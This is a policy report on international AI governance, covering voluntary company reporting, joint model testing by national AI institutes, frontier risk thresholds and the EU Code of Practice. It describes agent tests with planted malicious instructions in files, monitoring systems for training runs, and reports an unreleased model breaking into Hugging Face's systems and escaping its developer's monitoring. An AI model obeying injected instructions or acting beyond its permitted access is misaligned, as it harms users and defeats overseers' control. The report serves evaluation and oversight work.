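The OECD's due diligence guidance shows a different problem, which is that two frameworks can have different purposes. Due diligence is the process by which a company looks for harm that its business may do to people, society or the environment, and deals with it. The OECD published general guidance on this in 2018 and has since issued a version for AI. It belongs with the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which the G7 mentions in the Hiroshima Code as a standard for the private sector. The guidance has six steps: adopt a policy, identify harms, prevent or reduce them, track the results,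 communicate, and help to put right the harm done. An illustrative crosswalk to the Code might look like this:

| Hiroshima Code | Nearest due diligence step | Typical evidence for the Code | What due diligence would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1: test for risks | Identify harms | Red-teaming results for a model | Who could be hurt, how badly, and through which business partners |
| Action 2: monitor and fix | Track the results | A bug bounty and a misuse-detection system | Evidence that the fixes reduced the harm |
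| Action 3: publish limitations | Communicate | A technical report at release | An account that the people affected can find and understand |
| No equivalent | Help to put right the harm | None | An apology, compensation or some other remedy |

Every match in the first three rows is reasonable, but a red-teaming report on a model's cyber capabilities would be poor evidence that a company had considered Brazilian shopkeepers. The last row is worse, because a company could follow all eleven actions of the Code and never offer anything to a person its product had harmed. A crosswalk still helps find such gaps and spares companies from collecting the same documents twice. It is much less useful as a reason for a regulator to accept one framework's report in place of another's.

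### Are the reports worth having?

One argument for the reports is that preparing them can help the company itself. Bogen and colleagues found that the process can help organisations clarify responsibilities and identify gaps. A company can benefit in this way even if no one outside it reads the report.

The reports also contain public statements that people can later use to hold a company to account, though some are much easier to use than others. Anthropic wrote that it publishes a system card, a technical report on a model's abilities and safety tests, or an addendum to one, with each model release. Anyone can check this by comparing releases with published cards and addenda, and one release without either would prove the statement wrong. OpenAI wrote that it "typically" publishes cards for significant releases that advance the frontier or bring new risks. If a card were missing, OpenAI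 could say that the release was not significant.

However, participation was voluntary. Companies with poor practices can choose not to report, as can companies with good practices that lack the time. The OECD's 77% is therefore a share of 26 organisations that volunteered to describe their own practices, and the share among all companies that use agents is probably lower.

Even willing companies do not always report. When the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, it named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report. By 30 November, fewer than half had a report on the OECD's list. Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral AI were among those missing. They still have time, because the OECD has moved the cut-off for its next analysis from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027. But at least nine of the 25 organisations from the first round had gone more than a year without a new report, which was grounds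 for removal under the version 1 rules.

Companies also have a say in how much the reporting reveals. Microsoft took part in the OECD task force that developed version 2.0. According to Bogen and colleagues, University of Tokyo researchers met objections when they interviewed 11 first-round participants and proposed scoring or ranking the reports. Some of the objections may have been fair, because the reports differ so much. But a company also has reason to dislike a comparison that could show it doing worse than its rivals.

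The lack of verification is a more serious weakness than low participation, because it would remain even if more companies reported. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies should state which parts of a report an independent auditor has examined, when, and with what findings. The OECD would not have to inspect companies itself, but this would help only where a company had allowed an audit. They also suggest that governments and large customers consider good reports when they buy AI services. This would give companies a stronger reason to take part, but also to exaggerate, so buyers should ask for the audit findings along with the report.

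## Joint testing by national AI institutes

In the HAIP reports, companies describe their own tests and nobody checks what they report. A government that wants firmer evidence can have its own specialists test a model. At least ten jurisdictions now have an office that does this work, and since 2024 these offices have run three joint exercises, mainly to learn how to make a result from London comparable with one from Singapore. At first the results were not comparable, even when the teams had set out to run the same test.

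### The Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network). The new name leaves out "safety", which the American and British institutes had already dropped from theirs. They are now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the Network has refocused on the science of evaluation. The United Kingdom is its coordinator for 2026 and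 took on the job of turning the members' discussions into written guidance.

Members also have national reasons for taking part. CAISI wants to promote innovation, "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
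|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Testing methods | Safeguards in different languages | AI agents: fraud, data leaks and cyberattack skills |
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two in the fraud and leaks strand, two in the cyber strand, all unnamed |
| Languages | English, plus one test in 14 languages | 10 | 9 for fraud and leaks |
| Tasks | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 per language for fraud and leaks; 119 for cyber |
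| Who ran the tests | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia | Singapore for fraud and leaks; UK, EU and Australia for cyber; France and South Korea ran variations |
| Scoring | Comparison with known answers | One AI judge, and people | Two AI judges and people for fraud and leaks; a hidden string to find for cyber |

### The exercises of November 2024 and February 2025

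A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring the answers. The three institutes included some easy benchmarks in the November 2024 exercise because they were testing their own methods more than the model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that their scores still differed by more than five percentage points.

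The teams shared their code and read each other's transcripts. They traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text, and to limits on the length of that text. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the United States and 94.8% for the United Kingdom. Someone who saw only the original scores might have thought Singapore had tested a worse model.

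In the SQuAD2.0 reading test, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The American team spent extra time refining detailed instructions and scored 82.7. The Singapore and United Kingdom teams used basic instructions and scored 77.5 and 73.3. No bug caused the gap of more than nine points between the highest and lowest scores. Each score is a fair result for the prompt that produced it, so none measures the model independently of its prompt.

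The February 2025 exercise tested whether a model that behaves well in English also does so in other languages. Singapore tested two models with prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, and with attempts to trick them into breaking their rules (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). Every member except the United States took part. An AI judge marked each answer as acceptable or not, and human annotators then marked the answers too.

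Human graders judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues name the two models but don't say which earned which score. Results were usually slightly worse in other languages than in English, but on privacy both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

The AI judge disagreed with the humans on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In Cantonese, English, Kiswahili and Malay the figure was 5% or less. They disagreed most often because the judge had accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

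The teams also found that some harms depend on national law. One prompt involved the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian annotators pointed out that this copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested what it was meant to there. Two institutes could therefore correctly give different marks to the same answer to the same prompt.

### The agent exercise of July 2025

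The July 2025 exercise was the hardest of the three to design because it tested agents, which take a series of actions, so testers had to judge what an agent did along the way as well as its final answer. It was also the largest at the time, with nine members taking part: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States did not take part, although the cyber testers used CAISI's version of one benchmark. The US absence matters because so many frontier developers are American.

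Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks. It gave two agents the same 156 tasks in each of nine languages, as Seah, Zheng and colleagues report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks, and the rest of the tasks came from existing benchmarks. Model A was a large closed model and Model B a smaller open-weight one. The agents used simulated tools, which could do no real damage.

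What counted as a pass depended on the situation:

| Situation | Example | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | Find a fake passport | The agent refuses | The agent does all or part of it |
| The request is harmless, but a file or web page contains a malicious instruction | Read a file that tells the agent to send the user's money to a stranger | The agent ignores or refuses the instruction | The agent obeys it, even partly, or refuses the harmless request |
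| The request is harmless but easy to handle dangerously | Post some tweets, one of which contains a password | The agent avoids the harm or asks for clarification | The agent causes harm, refuses, or cannot operate the tools |

Human annotators passed Model A on 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, with an average of about 46%. They passed Model B on 14% to 35%, with an average of about 23%. The best results in the February exercise, which involved only conversation, had reached about 99%.

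An agent also failed if it could not work the tools, so Model B was not necessarily dangerous 77% of the time. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong during execution. Incompetence can also make an agent look safer than it is. The Canadian team found that in Farsi the agents often started a harmful task but could not finish it because they could not use the translated tools. The team expects these agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

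The French team concluded that testers should report results for each situation separately. This seems right. An agent that refuses everything would pass every task in the top row of the table but fail the harmless requests in the other two rows, and an overall average would not show this difference.

Two AI judges also marked the agents' work. The verdicts of Model C, a large closed model, differed from those of the human annotators in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language. For Model D, a smaller open-weight model, the range was 23% to 41%. The averages were about 23% and 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account. The human annotators recognised the request as malicious, but the AI judges classed it as harmless.

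The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but in Mandarin both judges were stricter. An institute therefore cannot correct a judge's scores by subtracting the same number of points from each. The human marks are also an imperfect standard, because annotators disagreed on questions such as whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name.

The UK led the strand on cyberattack skills and ran the tests with the EU AI Office and Australia. Two open-weight models, Model E and Model F, attempted 40 "capture the flag" tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from the Intercode benchmark. These tasks are security puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. They need no judge, because the string is either right or wrong. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results.

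Each model had ten attempts at each task. The teams then changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the results. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded on 67.5% of attempts at Intercode and 10.5% at Cybench. A government would therefore learn very little from hearing that a model "solved two-thirds of cyber tasks" without knowing which benchmark was used.

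Most of the other changes made little difference. Doubling the amount of text an agent could read and write, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes. Removing a tool mattered little because the agents usually found another way to run the same commands. But both models were fairly weak, and Seah and colleagues warn that a tight token limit could make a more capable model look worse than it is.

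### What two institutes must fix before they compare results

The exercises show that many details can spoil a comparison. In July 2026 the Network published its first guidance on the subject, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Two institutes that want comparable results should settle the following, roughly in this order.

1. **The model version.** A name is not enough, because developers update their models. The company that hosts a model also matters. Some hosts compress it to save money or shorten the text it can take in, which can change its abilities. The institutes should record the version, the host and whether the safeguards were on.
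2. **The prompt.** Both institutes should use the same wording and the same number of worked examples, unless they have agreed to find the best prompt for each model.
3. **The language.** A literal translation can change the task. For the Hindi tests, Singapore replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money, which Indian users would know.
4. **The tools and the test environment.** One Intercode task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four failures in ten attempts. Signs of faults in the test environment appeared in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's.
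5. **The number of attempts.** Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task each time, it has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries. One institute could report 30% and another 97%, and both would be right.
6. **The inference settings.** These control how the model produces its answer. They include temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of words), the token limit, and how long the model may reason before it answers.
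7. **The scoring rule.** The institutes need the same definition of success, the same treatment of half-finished tasks and the same judge. They also have to decide what to do with answers that nobody can assess.
8. **The effort spent drawing out the capability.** Evaluators call this elicitation. A team that spends a month improving its prompts and tools will usually get more out of a model than a team that spends an afternoon.

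Even careful teams can misreport how test settings affect results. Seah and colleagues report in the body of their results that Model E got worse at high temperatures and that Model F was largely unaffected. Their key findings swap the two models, and UK AISI's summary repeats the swap. The detailed figures support the claim that Model E got worse. An official who read only the summary would take special care over the temperature setting for the wrong model.

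Institutes may need different rules for producing answers and for scoring them. NAAIMES recommends that scoring should always be the same, but that the prompts and settings should depend on the question the test is meant to answer. A buyer choosing between two models for the same office software may want identical prompts. An institute that wants to know the worst a model could do should look for the best prompt for each model, because an attacker would do the same. The institutes could then agree to use equal amounts of staff time and computing power in that search.

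Published results rarely contain enough detail for such a comparison. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

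### When a gap may be chance

Suppose two institutes have fixed all eight details. One finds that a model succeeds on 30% of 200 tasks, and the other finds 38% on 200 different tasks of the same kind. The gap could come from the difference in tasks, so it doesn't by itself show that the second institute found a more dangerous model or was better at testing.

The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary by chance if the institute drew a new set of tasks. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

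- For the 30% result: √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) = 3.2 percentage points.
- For the 38% result: √(0.38 × 0.62 / 200) = 3.4 points.
- For the gap between them: √(3.2² + 3.4²) = about 4.7 points.

The 8-point gap is only 1.7 times its standard error. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +17 points, so the results are consistent with either no difference or a large one. The institutes should report that the result is inconclusive and run more tasks. With about 550 tasks each, they would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 8 points.

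In the agent exercise, Model A passed 57.1% of the tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. If the two sets of tasks were unrelated, that gap of 9.7 points would have a standard error of 5.6 points, so it too might be due to chance.

The Farsi tasks were in fact translations of the English ones, so testers can use a better method and compare the results task by task. If the two institutes in the earlier example had used the same 200 tasks, both might have succeeded on 50, only the first on 10, and only the second on 26. The totals would still be 30% and 38%, but the standard error of the gap would fall to about 2.9 points, making chance an unlikely explanation. The institutes can calculate this only if they share the result of every task, which is a good reason to exchange more than headline scores.

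Ten attempts at each of 200 tasks provide less information than one attempt at each of 2,000 tasks, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. In the cyber tests, the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. NIST's AI 800-3 describes statistical methods that can often measure the uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely.

None of these calculations would have revealed Singapore's original GSM8K error. A standard error measures only the uncertainty that comes from chance in the choice of tasks, so it can be small even when faulty software has made the result wrong.

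### The July 2026 guidance

The Network took about 18 months to develop its guidance from the exercises and meetings. In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should state their purpose in advance, report uncertainty and make their work repeatable. NIST called this a "preliminary consensus". The longer document followed in July, when the members met in Seoul.

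It draws heavily on NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary US document on how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2 as a draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. AI 800-2 was still a draft when the Network cited it in July.

NAAIMES wrote the guidance mainly for third-party evaluators, meaning outside organisations that test models for governments or companies. Some of the advice is specific enough for another person to check:

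- Keep complete logs of the model's answers and the AI judge's decisions, along with the model version, the host, the settings and the version of the test code.
- Compare the AI judge with human markers on a representative sample.
- Use separate tasks for improving the prompts and for producing the final score.
- Look for signs that the model cheated, or recognised that it was under test.

Using separate tasks for tuning and scoring prevents a team from tuning its prompts to the questions whose results it will report. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. In the example above, that would leave only 40 to 60 of the 200 tasks for scoring. With 50 tasks each, the standard error of the gap between the two institutes would be about 9 points, which is larger than the gap. The guidance allows other proportions, but a small benchmark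 may not have enough tasks for both purposes.

The larger problem is what the guidance leaves out. It covers automated tests of models, mostly of what they can do. It does not cover:

- tests of agents,
- attempts to break a model's safeguards,
- tests of how a model tends to behave,
- studies of how much a model helps a person to do harm, or
- the interpretation of results.

This list includes much of what governments most want to know. They can learn little from a multiple-choice test about the dangers that worried the Paris signatories, such as models that escape their operators' control. Starting with the simplest kind of test was sensible, and NAAIMES says that many of its practices also apply to agents. But the Network ran its agent exercise a year before this guidance appeared, and many companies now use agents. The members have said they will give agents particular attention next.

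### Testing systems rather than models

Singapore's institute has begun to fill one of the gaps. Most people use an AI model as part of a system that also includes instructions, data, filters and tools. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends testing the whole system in conditions close to real use. It advises evaluators to access the system the way its users do, and to reproduce its memory and its connections to other software. It also advises them to test an isolated copy, so that a failed test does not send real emails or delete real files. Such a test could have revealed that the office assistant in the earlier example from Brazil had excessive permissions.

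Singapore AISI suggests two ways to set a pass mark. The evaluator can list failures that are unacceptable however good the average result is, or compare the system with an earlier version, a similar product or a person doing the same job. Both are useful to a company deciding whether to release a product, but less useful to a regulator, because two companies may treat different failures as unacceptable.

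Realism also makes results harder to compare. A test that closely copies a Brazilian shop's office software is less useful for predicting how a system would perform in a Japanese hospital. Singapore AISI accepts that system results are difficult to compare and calls for shared reporting standards. A practical compromise would be to test every system on a small common set of tasks, then add tasks specific to its use.

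### What testers should disclose

Institutes can compare results only if they share their methods with each other. Some of that information is dangerous, such as a prompt that reliably gets round a model's safeguards. Publishing a test's questions can also ruin the test, because developers may later train models on them, deliberately or not.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's department for innovation and industry (ISED), recommends that evaluators be open by default, with specific exceptions. They should always publish a test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results, and any conflict of interest. They should withhold dangerous test questions, attack methods, and enough of the test set to keep the test useful.

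How much an institute should hold back depends on the audience. Suppose an institute finds a prompt that makes a model help with cyberattacks. The developer needs the prompt to fix the problem. Other institutes might receive it under secure conditions so they can check their own models. The public should learn how the institute ran the test and how confident it is in the result, but not the prompt.

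*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) takes a similar position on exchanges within the Network. It recommends that the British and American institutes, both in countries with frontier AI companies, share some kinds of information, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

These proposals are more precise than the Paris promise to publish "non-sensitive" findings, but the evaluator still decides alone what to withhold. One remedy would be to let another institute see the withheld material and confirm there was a good reason to withhold it.

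The joint exercises fall short of the Canadian standard. Seah and colleagues do not name the models they tested, so nobody outside the exercise can repeat the tests on the same models or warn their users. There is a case for withholding the names, because publishing them would have encouraged readers to rank the models on a single run. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says the aim was improving testing methods, "not ranking models". This reason for withholding names will be much weaker once the institutes trust their methods.

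### Questions the members have left open

In February the members listed five open questions: how to test systems, what to disclose, whether every test should start from a theory of how harm could occur, what evaluators should do first when money is short, and how flexible a standard report form should be.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the French institute's partial answer to the problem of cost. The institute advises evaluators to ask first which decision the test will inform and what result would change it, then to start with a cheap test and go deeper only if they find something.

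The report form probably matters most for comparisons between countries. ISED wants templates to stay flexible because tests vary so much, but too much flexibility would make the forms as hard to compare as the HAIP reports. The institutes could make the eight details above compulsory and leave the rest of the form open.

### What the exercises bind anyone to do

The exercises and the guidance create no legal duties. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as "technical organisations", and their guidance lists what evaluators "should" do. Taking part does not oblige an institute to test any particular model, a company to provide one, or a government to accept another country's result. The members also have not agreed on what score counts as dangerous, so the consequences of a bad result depend largely on the thresholds each developer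 has set for itself.

Any legal force for joint testing has to come from national or EU law. Tiedrich (2026), in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, expects that even mature evaluations could be voluntary in some jurisdictions and mandatory in others. The link between joint testing and law is clearest in the EU, where the AI Office took part in the agent exercise and also supervises the providers of general-purpose models. The EU Code already requires signatories to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible. The Network's list of records to keep would be a reasonable way to check this, though companies in countries without such a rule can ignore the list.

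## Risk thresholds under the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to write a document setting its own risk thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which it would add safeguards, delay or stop. When a government institute finds that a model is good at hacking, what happens next depends largely on the developer's document.

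### What the companies promised

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) covers a wider group than the Paris Declaration. Its signatories include Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as Samsung and Naver of South Korea and Zhipu.ai of China.

*Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, summarises the main undertakings. Each company would publish a safety framework that names the thresholds at which a risk would become "intolerable" unless reduced, and explains how the company plans to keep its models below them. If mitigations could not keep a model below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it.

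The last promise is strong for a voluntary text because it covers development as well as release. But each company decides which risks are intolerable, so a company that set its thresholds high enough could keep the promise for years without changing anything.

The companies were supposed to publish their thresholds before the Paris summit of February 2025. By December 2025, four more companies had joined the original 16. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies. Six of the original 16 were not on its list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Some of them may have had internal policies, but these would not have met the commitment to publish.

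According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed at the same summit to develop shared thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities would pose "severe risks" without mitigation. The declaration later signed at the Paris summit contains no thresholds.

### Cyber thresholds at three companies

The table compares OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google's Frontier Safety Framework on cyber capability. The companies revise these documents often, so each column refers to a dated version.

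| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Google, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | "Critical": the model can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected systems without human help. A lower level, "High", covers models that make attacks much easier to scale up | No formal threshold. Cyber operations are on a list of capabilities to investigate | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
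| **Evidence** | Automated tests, then deeper tests by experts | Consultation with cyber experts | "Early warning" tests, with an alert level set below the threshold |
| **Safeguard** | At High, before release. At Critical, during development too, with a halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Nothing fixed. The company will consider phased release or restricted access | A safety case (a written argument that the risk is acceptable) before release, and protection against theft of the model |
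| **Who decides** | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Google's own governance bodies |
| **Main versions** | December 2023 and April 2025, with another rewrite announced in August 2026 | September 2023, October 2024, two revisions in 2025, and a new version in February 2026 | May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025 |

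OpenAI bases its thresholds on what a model can do, while Google bases its thresholds on how much harm would result. That harm also depends on who has access to the model and how good the world's defences are. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google's if most potential targets had already fixed their software.

Neither threshold is an operational standard, because two competent testers could watch the same attack and disagree about whether the target was "well-protected", how many systems count as "many", or whether the likely harm was "severe". At each company, employees or board members settle these questions.

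OpenAI and Anthropic have also weakened their promises to stop. OpenAI's April 2025 policy allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI discloses the change publicly and judges that it will not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, drops the general promise to stop training whenever safeguards fall short. Anthropic reasoned that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

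That is a serious argument, but it is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which the companies made no exception for what competitors do. If every company may relax its rules because another has, one careless developer can lower the standard for all of them.

### What happened when a model reached the line

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is the best available evidence that a company's own threshold can change what it does. On 18 August 2026, the company reported preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that Astra might reach the Critical level. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first of its models to be rated Critical.

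In between, the company accepted delays and extra computing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that it paused about two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold. It also required a new monitoring system for its most capable training runs. The system checks every token the model produces, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and adds roughly 20% to the computing needed.

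OpenAI attributed the changes both to Astra's cyber skills and to a recent incident in which one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It would probably have tightened its monitoring even if Astra had been worse at hacking, so the threshold does not deserve all the credit.

The incident also showed that a threshold fails to protect people if the developer finds out too late that a model has crossed it. OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and therefore had not been monitoring it. Developers can reduce this danger by applying some safeguards to every powerful model, whatever its test results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes isolated environments during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release.

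The 30-minute target is more precise than most promises about mitigation, since an inspector could stage a suspicious action and time the alert. But a monitor that caught only half of all dangerous actions would still meet the target if it flagged those within 30 minutes. A usable standard would also specify the share of dangerous actions that the monitor must catch, the kinds of action to test it on, and who has to respond to alerts outside working hours.

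### One test result under three frameworks

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of OpenAI's two newest Astra models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model failed every time. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI concluded that the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

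"Supported" is the right word because OpenAI's threshold refers to many well-protected systems, and this was one simulated network with no active defenders. A set-up error also gave the models some access they should not have had. However, the designers had not deliberately left a way in, so the models had to find their own.

The result creates no new duty for OpenAI, which had already rated both models Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks. The Critical rating requires strong safeguards, but UK AISI ran the test with the cyber safeguards switched off, so the result doesn't show whether they are strong enough.

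If a Google model had produced the same result, it would presumably have set off the early warning. Google would then have had to judge whether the model could cause severe additional harm. It would have needed a safety case before release if it decided that the model could, but not if it decided that good defences would limit the harm.

**Anthropic.** Under the May 2025 text, the result would not automatically trigger any action. Anthropic would consult experts and consider restricting access. It might well end up more cautious than the other two, but an outsider could not point to a rule it had to follow.

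The same evidence could therefore lead to compulsory safeguards at one company, a judgement about harm at another and a discussion at the third. The Network is working on making the tests more comparable, but that would not remove this difference. UK AISI expects to test other developers' models, and if one matches Astra's result, the public will be able to see how its developer responds.

No government had to act on the result either. UK AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. It also cannot order a company to delay a release. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre did respond with useful advice, but it addressed the possible victims, telling organisations to reassess their own resilience.

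Two weeks earlier, British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had described this gap in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They listed ten weaknesses in the country's arrangements, including that it has not defined acceptable risks and has no power to restrict or halt deployment. They also noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the public assessment of a model differs from the company's. The two assessments agreed in the Astra case, so what happens when they differ is still unknown.

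### Acceptable risk under the EU Code

The EU has made part of the Seoul commitments mandatory for companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. These companies must write a safety framework, apply it and send it to the AI Office, but they still choose how much risk is acceptable.

Under Measure 1.1 of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the framework has to contain:

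- the points during development at which the company will run extra, lighter tests,
- the company's criteria for accepting a risk, including its risk tiers, with reasons,
- the safeguards it would need at each tier,
- an estimate of when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far, and
- an explanation of whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed.

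The company must finalise the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond anything the company's models have reached, according to the Future of Life Institute's overview. This prevents a company from setting its highest tier at a level its models have already reached.

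The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for abilities that the tests missed and safeguards that may fail. The size of this margin can determine which safeguards a model needs. In a hypothetical case, a company sets a tier at solving 50% of a fixed set of simulated cyberattacks, and its new model solves 42%. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the company treats the score as 47% and the model stays below the tier. With a margin of 10 points, it treats the score as 52% and the model needs the next set of safeguards. Two companies could have sensible reasons for choosing these different margins and so treat identical models differently.

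Still, the Code improves on the Seoul text in several ways. Every signatory has to assess cyber offence, so a company cannot leave it out of its framework. Signatories must record and explain each change to the framework, and reassess the framework at least once a year. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days. If a company moves a threshold shortly before its next model would have crossed it, officials can see the change and ask why.

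Officials would find it harder to show that a particular threshold was too high, because the Commission has set no common level of acceptable cyber risk to compare it with. They would have to challenge the company's reasoning instead, and a company with good lawyers and lengthy technical documentation could defend a wide range of thresholds.

### The British plan for best practice

UK AISI has chosen to start with methods rather than thresholds. On 12 October 2026 it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the technical practices it considers most urgent and how it plans to develop them with companies and other governments. The plan followed the prime minister's commitment in September to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems.

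The institute's reason for acting now is that risks are appearing earlier, while companies are still developing their models. This is a fair criticism of frameworks that focus on release. Google's safety case for cyber risk, for example, is due before a model goes to outside users, but by then the company's own staff may have been using it for months.

UK AISI hopes the resulting best practice could later inform formal technical standards, but it is not seeking to make anything compulsory. That makes sense because it has no legal powers and needs companies to keep giving it access to their models, which some might stop doing if it began to behave like a regulator. The drawback is that a company can take part in the discussions and agree that a practice is good without adopting it.

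The MPs on the committee want the government to go further. They think a government answerable to Parliament should decide which risks society should accept. A British law would have limited reach, because companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Britain could still set conditions for selling a model to British customers, but that would do little about a dangerous model that a company used only internally in California.

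### OpenAI's call for joint action

In October 2026, OpenAI published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which called for harmonised frameworks, stronger public institutions to test models before release, and joint action by the leading developers to control the pace of progress.

OpenAI's call for joint action comes closest to a shared limit on capability. Under the Seoul commitments, each company holds back only when its own model reaches its own threshold. OpenAI wants the leading developers to act together, with governments changing the developers' incentives and helping with monitoring and coordination. That would answer the objection that a company which pauses alone lets less careful developers set the pace.

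OpenAI promised concrete proposals on pacing "soon". Developers that agreed to slow down together would all need to run the same test in the same way and have an outsider check the results. UK AISI could do this for cyber skills, since it already has the tests, but only while developers choose to give it their models.

OpenAI was more definite about cybersecurity. It wants governments to require developers, the services that host models, the firms that deploy them and users to secure the systems they control. These would be binding rules on mitigation, and OpenAI would have to obey them too. But a government would have to define "secure" for each group before anyone could check compliance.

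### Who should set the thresholds?

Developers know their models best. They see the results during training, often months before any outsider, and can change a threshold within weeks of discovering a new danger, while a legislature would take years. Having different frameworks also allows some experimentation. If Google's alert level below the threshold works well, other developers can copy it.

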